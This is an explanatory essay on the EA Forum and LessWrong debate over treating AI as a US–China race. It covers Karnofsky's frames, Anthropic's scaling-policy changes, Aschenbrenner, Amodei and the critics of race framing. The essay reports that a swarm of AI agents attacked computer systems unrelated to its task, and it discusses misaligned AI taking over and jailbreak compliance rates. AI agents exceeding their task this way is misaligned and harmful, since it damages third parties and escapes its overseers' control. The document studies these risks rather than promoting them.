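# How effective altruists and LessWrong rationalists debated US–China AI race framing

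## The question and Holden Karnofsky's two frames

Effective altruism is a social movement that began around 2010. Its members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many came to rank a catastrophe from artificial intelligence among the world's most pressing problems. They discuss it on the EA Forum and on LessWrong, a site the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who want to reason more accurately. LessWrong's regulars call themselves rationalists. The two groups overlap heavily, and many posts appear on both sites.

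Between 2023 and 2025, writers on the two forums argued over whether people who fear an AI catastrophe should help the United States stay ahead of China in AI. The question came from American politics, where officials and company heads increasingly described AI development as a contest with China that one side must win. This view is called "race framing". Some writers favored helping the United States stay ahead. Others thought the race itself was the danger and wanted no part in it. A third group hoped to slow China by withholding computer chips, without speeding up America.

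Most of the argument concerned AI that did not yet exist. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans; superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If alignment fails in a powerful enough system, it could lead to loss of control, where AI systems act on their own goals and humans can no longer stop or correct them. That outcome would be about as bad whether the system came from the United States or China. If alignment succeeds, though, it matters a great deal who builds the first such system, because the builder may gain enormous power.

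The main events around the debate were these:

- October 2022: the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- November 2023: Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, where the United States and China signed the same declaration on AI risk.
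- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, which urged America to win.
- October 2024: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that democracies scale AI quickly, restrict rivals' chips and bargain from strength.
- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best American ones of the time.
- July 2025: the Trump administration published an AI plan under the title "Winning the Race".
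- December 2025: President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to China.

### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky had already named the two sides of the dilemma. He cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In *How to make the best of the most important century?*, Karnofsky (2021) asked how to prepare for AI that could automate scientific and technological progress. He estimated a little over a 10% chance that such AI would arrive by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060, so the choice he described was probably decades away.

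In what he called the caution frame, many of the worst outcomes come from building such AI too fast or too recklessly. He ranked four ways the transition could go. The worst is misaligned AI, in which systems with their own objectives spread through space and push humans aside or drive them extinct. The next worst is "adversarial technological maturity", in which people control their AI systems, but the systems can copy themselves without limit, and rival countries or coalitions rush to outgrow one another, perhaps to the point of war. One totalitarian regime might permanently entrench itself across large parts of the galaxy.

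The second-best outcome is negotiation and governance, in which countries agree in advance on limits, such as how many digital people each may create and in what region of space. The best is reflection, an idea Karnofsky took from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which the world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people take a long time to decide what they want from the future. Karnofsky allowed for exceptions to this ranking, noting that a rivalry could be worse than misaligned AI if it ended with power in the hands of people who deliberately inflict suffering.

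Someone who accepts this ranking has reason to build trust between the major powers. Karnofsky suggested pushing back against hawkish foreign policy and creating an AI version of Pugwash, the conferences that brought scientists together to reduce the risk of military conflict. He also suggested discouraging governments and investors from investing heavily in AI research, and asking laboratories to think hard before they publish or scale up their work. Delay would allow more time for alignment research and diplomacy.

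The competition frame starts with a question the ranking leaves open, which is which country gets there first. If a country develops the technology first, its government will make many of the decisions about what follows, and the people who run the leading laboratories will have unusual influence too. So it could matter enormously whether the leading country is authoritarian, whether its officials understand the stakes, and whether they would use the technology to entrench one group's power. Karnofsky wrote that he could not name a government he felt great about on that last test. People who think this way might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries or try to speed up laboratories whose leaders they trust, but those actions look harmful in the caution frame.

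Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition, for reasons mostly unrelated to its merits. He thought people are stirred more by helping good guys beat bad guys than by avoiding a disaster nobody intended, and that they are overconfident about who the good guys are. Helping a favoured country or company develop AI faster is also lucrative and exciting, while restraint seldom is. And people can picture falling behind a frightening rival more easily than they can picture misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction. He worried that this would lead to a rush to deploy unsafe systems.

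These reasons to suspect a bias do not show that the competition frame is wrong, and Karnofsky did not claim they did. He put "serious weight on both frames" and was unsure which mattered more. He thought much depended on how hard alignment is. People who expect it to be very hard tend to favour caution, because rushing raises the odds of the worst outcome, while people who expect it to be easy tend to focus on who will control the finished technology. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which estimates of the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%, with answers spread throughout that range.

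The frames also don't map neatly onto policies. Karnofsky observed that someone could hold the caution frame and still want to move fast now, so that one country gains a clear enough lead to take its time later and prioritize avoiding misaligned AI. He raised this as a possibility and did not argue for it. Much of the later case for an American lead relies on this reasoning, which holds only if the lead grows large enough to be useful and whoever has it actually slows down.

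### From funder to Anthropic

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Karnofsky wrote about what governments, chiefly the United States, could do. He was nervous about most of the options because governments seemed to him far too drawn to the competition frame and not receptive enough to the idea that AI might endanger everyone at once. They also have more trouble than companies dropping rules and projects that no longer make sense. So he first suggested that they avoid premature action, including any push to make AI more capable. He also wanted them to fund alignment research, help companies with information security, and hire people who could weigh both frames.

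His top concrete suggestion was that governments gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. A government needed to know if a rival was close to deploying something dangerous, and knowing that no rival was close could prevent a paranoid race. The advice serves both frames, though he worried most about governments racing on bad information.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president and a cofounder. That July, Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin put the family's stake in the tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions, and asked whether it distorted Karnofsky's judgement. Karnofsky called the concern "totally legitimate". He said money had never driven his decisions, but he did not expect anyone to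 believe him, and listeners should weigh his arguments with his incentives in mind.

Karnofsky spoke most clearly about China in the same interview, where he called keeping a US lead in AI a "legit" goal, partly because he prefers democratic government. He also thought a country with a big lead might find it easier to propose that everyone stop racing, because in a close race a single defector could win by breaking the deal. In his view, it also helped that the United States probably had a higher concentration of AI workers who worried about safety, though he said this could change. When Wiblin raised the idea of using a lead to crush China, Karnofsky said he would not be excited about that goal. He wondered whether the United States should instead announce that it wanted to get through the transition without big changes in the balance of power.

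This is more favorable to an American lead than anything he wrote in 2021 or 2023. But he still treated the lead as a means to a deal to slow down, which is a goal of the caution frame, and he did not call for faster American development to gain that lead. He told 80,000 Hours that, all else equal, he would like AI to move more slowly, and he rated humanity's handling of it close to zero out of ten.

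His view of the race had hardened. Karnofsky rejected the common picture, as Wiblin described it, in which each company or country would prefer to go slower but fears falling behind. He said too many of the players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and that they would celebrate and recruit more easily if Anthropic dropped out. Even if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he thought progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off on net.

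### Giving up the promise to pause alone

That view of rivals shaped a decision in February 2026. Anthropic had first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, requiring stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

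Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the pause. It turned the old safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry and committed Anthropic to publishing safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) took significant responsibility for the change, which he had spent about a year pushing for.

Karnofsky argued that the next levels of the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers, and that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the capabilities that would trigger this requirement. He saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without pausing, possibly for years, or making a comparable sacrifice. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because rivals would treat it as an opportunity.

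A pause would probably not work as an alarm either. Karnofsky described a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot yet convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic had switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out a risk, and more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Pausing in that zone would look like a false alarm. Karnofsky also wrote that the threat of a ruinous pause put enormous pressure on staff to conclude that their models fell below the danger threshold.

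He opposed promising in advance to pause alone, but did not rule out doing so in future. An appendix to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still commits the company to delay development if it has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay lasts only while Anthropic itself judges that it has a significant lead. This commitment applies the 2021 idea of using a lead to work on safety to a company.

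The main objection was that Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. He said he had been told to hold them to it, and that people who pointed out that the company could revise the policy had their concerns dismissed. Another commenter, aysja, wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise. If the prospect of a pause tempted staff to understate risks, aysja argued, that was a reason to doubt that the company could govern itself, and removing the pause was a strange remedy.

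Karnofsky replied that the policy had always allowed for revision and had warned that key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding promise and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". He guessed there was some truth in the claim that people had relied on it, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also denied that stricter commitments are always safer, arguing that a badly chosen one can force a company into the wrong action.

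The reply defends his own record better than the company's. Habryka agreed that his record had been consistent, but the company's document had used the word "commitment" nine months earlier, and Habryka said company staff had used it to answer critics.

Habryka also said that when people told him it was vital to beat China, he would answer that China would steal the finished models, and they would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing this. If Anthropic could never have achieved that security, this defence of racing rested on a mistake. It is hard to know how many people this argument misled. Another commenter, who had discussed AI security with funders and policy researchers, could not recall anyone citing Anthropic's policy.

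Karnofsky made no argument about China in the 2026 post. He mentioned states mainly as possible thieves, and the rivals he had in mind were companies near the frontier, which he declined to name. His reasoning would apply to any competitor that does not want to slow down, including a foreign government, but this does not mean he had become a hawk. He told aysja that he did not believe a race was inevitable.

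Anthropic's official explanation for the change differs from Karnofsky's. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) cites a "collective action problem" in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer pauses while others continue. Karnofsky agrees that a lone pause would fail, but denies that the others are waiting for a chance to stop. If the company is right, rivals might accept a deal that they could trust each other to keep. On Karnofsky's account, someone must first persuade them of the danger or compel them.

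The policy allows unilateral restraint, and Anthropic (2026) made this explicit in April by stating that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It used some of that freedom on 30 November 2026, when, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Halting general release sets the company back less than the halt to development that the old policy implied, but it is still a chance to see whether competitors treat one company's restraint as a warning or, as Karnofsky predicted, as an opening.

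## The case for helping the United States stay ahead

Karnofsky noted in 2021 that someone who feared reckless AI development might still want one country to move fast, so that it would have room to slow down later. Leopold Aschenbrenner developed this idea into a programme for the American government. He accepted that people might lose control of superintelligence, and argued that a comfortable lead over China was the best protection against both that danger and dictatorship.

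### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument begins with military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the *Situational Awareness* chapter on China, Aschenbrenner wrote that a country with superintelligence would in effect have billions of scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human. They could fit a century of military progress into less than ten years. That would give the country a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

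Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce a war as lopsided as the 1991 Gulf War, probably even against a nuclear power. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought the country with the lead in superintelligence could use better sensors to find submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

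The coalition already had its weapons, though, while a country ahead in AI research would first have to turn its designs into working machines. Aschenbrenner conceded that this might run into many obstacles, but replied that the leader would not need godlike inventions and that superhuman hacking alone might disable a rival's forces. If he is wrong and superintelligence takes a decade to change the military balance, a lead of a few months matters far less than he supposed.

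He also thought people were complacent about China. The country could already make 7-nanometre chips, an older technology but good enough for AI, and Huawei's AI chip cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. He expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total. American laboratories had better training methods, which he thought might soon be worth a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power. But their security was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the methods, or a finished model, and China could then race ahead with less caution.

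So far he looks more right about theft than about chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cited an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept up by smuggling American chips, using data centres abroad, and training their own models on the outputs of better American ones, which is called "distilling".

For readers who feared loss of control, the important argument was that a lead would give developers time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better AI systems. During it, developers might need to stop for six months to make sure they could still trust their models, or move much of their computing power into alignment research. A country two years ahead could "cash in" some of its lead to do this, but one only two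 months ahead would have "no margin at all for safety".

He called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that feared superintelligence would also see the advantage of building it first, and that a secret crash programme of a few months could defeat everyone who had kept the agreement. He wanted the United States to wait until it was clearly winning and then offer China a deal. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology, and in return the United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

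This deal also has a trust problem, since China would have to rely on the promises of a country that could by then destroy its nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner thought the losing side would have no option but to accept. But he also warned that countries about to fall behind for good would be strongly tempted to attack the leader's data centres before that happened. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that China will not accept any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

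Aschenbrenner's most urgent request was for tighter security at American laboratories, which he expected to leak the key methods within 12 to 24 months unless the country locked them down. He also wanted companies to build their largest data centres in the United States and to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial interest in the boom he was describing. Critics on the EA Forum replied in *Against Aschenbrenner* that his way of describing the contest made it more likely.

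### Amodei's entente and his call to slow down

Dario Amodei's plan of October 2024, known as the entente strategy, also calls for securing a lead first and making a deal afterwards. Anthropic's 2026 paper described two ways this might turn out by 2028. In the good scenario, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped the distillation, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set the rules. In the bad one, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and the Chinese government puts them to use faster in its economy, army and security services. Anthropic estimated that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months", so the good scenario requires it to grow a great deal in two years.

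The paper makes a safety argument similar to Aschenbrenner's, that if Chinese laboratories are close behind, companies will feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments will hesitate to regulate. But although Anthropic used the word "race", it warned that the word can wrongly suggest a finish line, and described an ongoing contest for advantage. This weakens the case for haste, because if nobody wins permanently, a country that falls behind for a year may still recover.

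By September 2026 Amodei had decided that AI companies were moving too fast, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He believed companies could gain that time without giving up America's lead if they coordinated.

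Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. But he asked for a law that would, among other things, make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic said it would adopt a 14-day wait itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answered the worry about China by arguing that America has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

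Amodei therefore still supports the chip restrictions and hopes democracies can bargain from strength, but he no longer wants them to scale as quickly as they can. It is unclear whether his company has slowed down. Early that November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. The finding predates the 14-day wait, but it gives reason to doubt that a leader will slow down just because it can.

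### Would an American-led future be better?

Both men assumed that Chinese dominance would be far worse than American dominance. Aschenbrenner's main reason was that a dictatorship could become permanent. Coups and revolts have ended many dictatorships, but a ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would have little to fear from either. He said he favoured democracy because he did not know which values were right, and free societies can correct their mistakes.

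A non-American writer on the EA Forum asked how good a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party would be. The writer took a broadly utilitarian view and discounted some familiar objections. This century's persecution of minorities, though terrible, would be a small part of the total harm in a future with trillions of people. A government that nobody could overthrow might have less need to censor, although the writer admitted that secure dictatorships have rarely loosened control. Superintelligence might also run a planned economy well enough to avoid catastrophic blunders, and the average person might live fairly well.

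The writer feared that such a future would miss most of the good it could have achieved. They had the impression that most recent moral progress, such as greater concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals, had started in the West, and that an open society was more likely to continue it. They took Taiwan as a sign that the obstacle was the Party, not Chinese culture. The post ended by favouring an American lead, but it recommended little that was new: continuing to deny China computing power, getting the US government to take AI seriously, and having more people in China work on AI safety.

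One commenter was torn but leaned slightly towards the Chinese-led future, saying that the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment is also more common in the West. Another replied with a survey of more than 1,000 people, in which about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of Americans consistently endorsed such punishment, though an online survey is weak evidence on such a strange question. The first commenter's stronger objection was that Western government might not survive the arrival of AGI, wherever it began. If so, the openness that the writer valued could disappear even if the United States won the race.

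A second Forum discussion was about whether the preference for America was just patriotism, and how anyone would defend it to an open-minded Chinese citizen whose village had gone from having no electricity to producing software engineers. Several people cited the Great Leap Forward, whose famine killed tens of millions, and China's treatment of the Uyghurs. One wrote that the United States does nothing comparable to the latter. In reply, an Indonesian contributor pointed to 1965, when the United States backed General Suharto and at least 500,000 people died in an anti-communist purge. Others added American support for coups in Iran, Guatemala and Congo.

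The examples are not fully comparable, because the worst Chinese cases are domestic and the worst American ones are foreign. If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, most people would be foreigners to it, so America's record abroad is arguably more relevant than China's record at home. But China has had much less power to misuse abroad, so its shorter list of foreign abuses is weak evidence that it would behave better.

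Another contributor asked whether preferring America would still make sense if one person controlled the first superintelligence. The question is especially hard for Aschenbrenner, who trusted democracy because it lets people challenge and replace their rulers. A president or company head with an obedient superintelligence might escape those checks as easily as a party leader could. The case for America then depends on whether its courts, elections and rival companies would prevent that.

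The most practical answer in the thread came from a writer who set national virtue aside and argued that a Chinese lead would make loss of control more likely, because China has far fewer people working on the dangers of superintelligence. Anthropic's paper has some supporting figures. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and when US government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The second result concerns misuse by people, which is a different problem from keeping control of an AI system. And the larger American safety community did not prevent the incident that alarmed Amodei.

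### When racing would pay

A simple calculation can show how these judgements combine. Let q be the amount by which racing cuts the chance that China leads, and C the loss if China does lead. Let p be the amount by which racing raises the chance of loss of control, and M the loss from that. Racing pays only if

q × C > p × M

Suppose, for illustration, that M is 100 and racing cuts the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points. If a Chinese lead would be 30% as bad as losing control, C is 30 and the benefit of racing is 0.20 × 30 = 6. Racing is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing control by less than 6 percentage points. If a Chinese lead would be as bad as losing control, C is 100 and the limit rises to 20 points.

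The Forum writer's reasoning can support either value of C. Someone focused on how well people would live might choose a low number, since the writer expected them to live fairly well, while someone who counts all the good such a future would miss might choose a number close to M.

The formula also leaves out the existing risk of losing control and any difference in safety culture. Who leads matters only if humans stay in control, so if there is already a 50% chance that they will not, the benefit roughly halves and the first limit falls to about 3 points. A weaker safety culture in China would raise the limit, because a Chinese lead would then bring extra danger. Aschenbrenner made the bolder claim that a long lead would lower the risk of losing control, which would make p negative and remove the trade-off. This requires the lead to be long enough and the leader to spend it on safety.

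### What caution costs

Opponents of AI regulation often say that safety rules would let China win. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed this in a November 2025 post on Astral Codex Ten, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. The main safety bills of the time, in California and New York, called for the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

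Alexander guessed that the tests might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion or more it might spend training its next major model. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would bring the full cost nearer to 1% of the cost of training, and he added another 1% for the next round of rules. Together these would shrink America's tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, America would lose three to six days.

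He thought safety rules might even help America, for example by making companies protect their models from Chinese spies. He argued that selling China advanced chips would damage America's lead far more than any safety bill under discussion.

Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that the direct cost of rules understates how much they slow an organisation down. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thought it slowed the business by far more. Rules also tend to grow, as financial regulation did after 2008. Krishnan thought the harm from delay depended on how quickly AI starts to improve itself and how soon China can catch up. If both happen fast, every month matters and slow rules could be disastrous, but if America's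 advantage is durable, a six-month delay might do no harm.

Krishnan did not measure how much speed Facebook lost, and he granted that its lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the loss. Alexander's 1% also included some delay. But money is a poor measure of delay, because a rule that costs almost nothing, such as Amodei's waiting period, can still keep a model out of use for two months. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the wait's effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). A 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they are far larger than three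 to six days. Alexander's estimate is reasonable for the laws he examined, but it is of little use for judging the stronger measures that Amodei now wants.

### How long the lead is

Whether America can take such measures and keep its lead depends on how far ahead it is. Anthropic admits its estimate of at least several months is uncertain, and companies in either country may have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap could be shorter or longer.

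A lead of several months would be well short of the one to two years that Alexander inferred from America's advantage in computing power. Smuggled chips and distillation may explain part of the difference. If the lead were only three months when superintelligence arrived, it would be close to the two-month case that Aschenbrenner considered the most dangerous, in which the leader has no time to spare. A 60–90 day wait observed only in America would use up most of that lead. His argument therefore supports lengthening the lead before relying on it, and gives much less reason to think that today's lead makes anyone safer.

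Even the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for might not be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If those talks fail and China seems set on racing, he thinks the United States should use its lead to resume research as slowly as it can without losing the race, while trying to slow China down.

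## The case against treating AI as a race

Lifland's fallback plan still has the United States trying to finish ahead of China. Other writers on the forums objected to that goal, arguing that finishing first would be worth little if nobody could control the resulting AI, and that talk of a race was helping to start one.

### Who gains from finishing first

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, answered Amodei's entente strategy the month it appeared, in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He distinguished an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. He considered the AI race a suicide race because he expected AGI to arrive before anyone knew how to control it. If the West scaled up quickly, he thought China would almost certainly follow, and both would cut corners on safety.

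Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had already worked through the payoffs in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). In her simplest game, two players each own 10 units and decide whether to spend 1 unit on building a weapon. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. In the suicide version, if either player builds, both lose everything they own. In a third version, this happens half the time. The table gives one player's average result.

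| | Arms race | Suicide race | Even odds of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, each side is better off building whatever its rival does, while in the suicide race it is better off not building. If the chance of ruin is 50%, each side's best move is to do the same as its rival.

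Under these rules, building alone is the better choice if the chance of ruin is below 45%, and joining a rival who is already building is the better choice if it is below 90%. Grace stressed that the numbers were invented and that extinction would be far more than ten times as bad as paying for the research. But raising the loss from ruin to 100 units changes only the first threshold, which falls to about 8%. The second stays at 90%, because a rival who builds exposes both players to ruin anyway. One commenter on Tegmark's post made the same objection, arguing that if the United States is confident that China will pursue AGI regardless, racing could be its best strategy even when an AI takeover is likely.

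That result assumes the second builder adds no danger, which Tegmark denied. A more elaborate model by Grace lets each player divide its effort between speed and safety. In one of her examples, a player does best to put all its effort into safety, even though the conditions seem to favor racing. Unaligned AI causes doom only 7% of the time, the rival puts no effort into safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory, and a player that works only on safety cannot finish first. But half the benefit of that player's safety work reaches the rival's system, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

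The example fails if the rival ignores the safety work, and friends who argued with Grace thought the rival might. They also feared that a foreign winner would make worse values permanent. Grace concluded only that small changes in the assumptions change the answer, so nobody should take it for granted that going fast serves even the racer's selfish interests.

People found it hard to accept that AI shouldn't be treated as a race when companies were so obviously racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) replied by comparing the companies to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, and argued that the hurry is no evidence that the horses contain treasure.

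How far this applies to AI depends on how likely loss of control is and how it compares with permanent dictatorship. Noosphere89, a commenter on *The Hopium Wars*, considered this the crux. They guessed that Amodei put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, but the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50–75% if nobody acts to prevent it. Another commenter pointed out that the two risks are linked, because a dictator can use AI to rule forever only if humans keep control of it. If dictatorship follows in half of the futures where humans keep control, its overall probability is 40% when the chance of keeping control is 80%, but 5% when that chance is 10%. So people who agree on how likely dictatorship would be if humans kept control can still disagree about racing, because they disagree about alignment.

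Tegmark argued that even someone who feared dictatorship much more than extinction would be crazy to build AGI without a convincing plan to control it. He thought both countries could keep improving AI they could control, and that nuclear deterrence would stop either from conquering the other. His argument is persuasive if controlling AGI is close to hopeless. But a commenter who agreed with most of his post thought there were already decent plans for aligning AI agents, and concluded that the competition was "not clearly a suicide race".

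Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", which he defined as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Companies would have to show quantitatively that their products were safe, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors do. AGI would stay off the market, like an unapproved drug, until someone met that standard. The rules would also cover the development of systems that might escape control.

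Several readers thought the definition assumed the problem was already solved. If tools are controllable by definition, advising people to build only tools amounts to advising them to build AI safely. It is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but much harder for the general assistants that customers want. A controllable assistant might also help someone build an uncontrollable AI. Another commenter expected costs to fall so far within ten years that people could build dangerous systems on home computers, and a ban would then require governments to monitor ever smaller machines. Tegmark was happy to wait a couple of decades for AGI, so his plan would have to keep working after costs had fallen that far.

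### Talking a race into existence

Gideon Futerman, in a July 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner on both forums, was more worried about the race narrative than the payoffs. He used securitisation theory, which studies how people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. That acceptance does not depend only on the size of the danger. If air pollution from a power station near a border kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, nobody expects that country to bomb the station, but if a missile kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a real possibility.

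Futerman relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who compared attempts to deal with ten threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. In Sears's account, great powers failed when they put national survival ahead of the common danger. After the Second World War, they considered placing atomic energy under international control, but came to fear losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons. They did better at protecting the ozone layer because they treated its loss as a shared problem.

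Futerman thought Aschenbrenner was pushing AI towards the first outcome. He counted 31 uses of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and 6 of "humanity". Of the 7 uses of "existential", 3 described a race with China and only 1 clearly referred to AGI's danger to humanity. These counts are decent evidence of what Aschenbrenner emphasised, but they cannot show that his forecast is wrong or that readers will start a race because of it. An author who cared mainly about humanity might still write about national security to get officials to listen.

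The historical argument is also weaker than it looks. Intense rivalry could lead governments both to talk about national survival and to refuse to cooperate, in which case changing how they talk would achieve little. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Futerman's definition of failure included not dealing with the threat, so part of his conclusion was true by definition. Futerman agreed that he had worded this poorly. An EA Forum reader objected that he had discussed narratives but neglected incentives, since each side would gain by secretly breaking a treaty, whatever language its leaders used. Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage where Aschenbrenner made this argument, but thought it far too brief to rule out a treaty.

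His best point was about Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on safety. Officials who gained that lead by treating AI as a matter of national survival for years may not relax once they are ahead. For the plan to work, someone would have to persuade them to change their attitude.

Some LessWrong readers accepted much of Aschenbrenner's forecast but also worried that it could be self-fulfilling. One was already planning around a future like the one he predicted, but felt that he had written the essay to bring it about. This reader disliked how the essay called outcomes inevitable and invited readers into a small circle of people who understood. Another agreed that he had neglected the alternatives, but thought he was more likely to be right about what to do. A third was moving towards his side out of political pessimism, hoping that national security officials could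 influence Republicans who would not listen to anyone else.

Four months later, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report whose top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Some forum members wondered whether their own movement was partly to blame for the recommendation.

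In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely looked for the evidence of a race. The 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages urging the United States to build it. Lovely also found basic errors in the report, including several references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry was close to ordinary market forecasts. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

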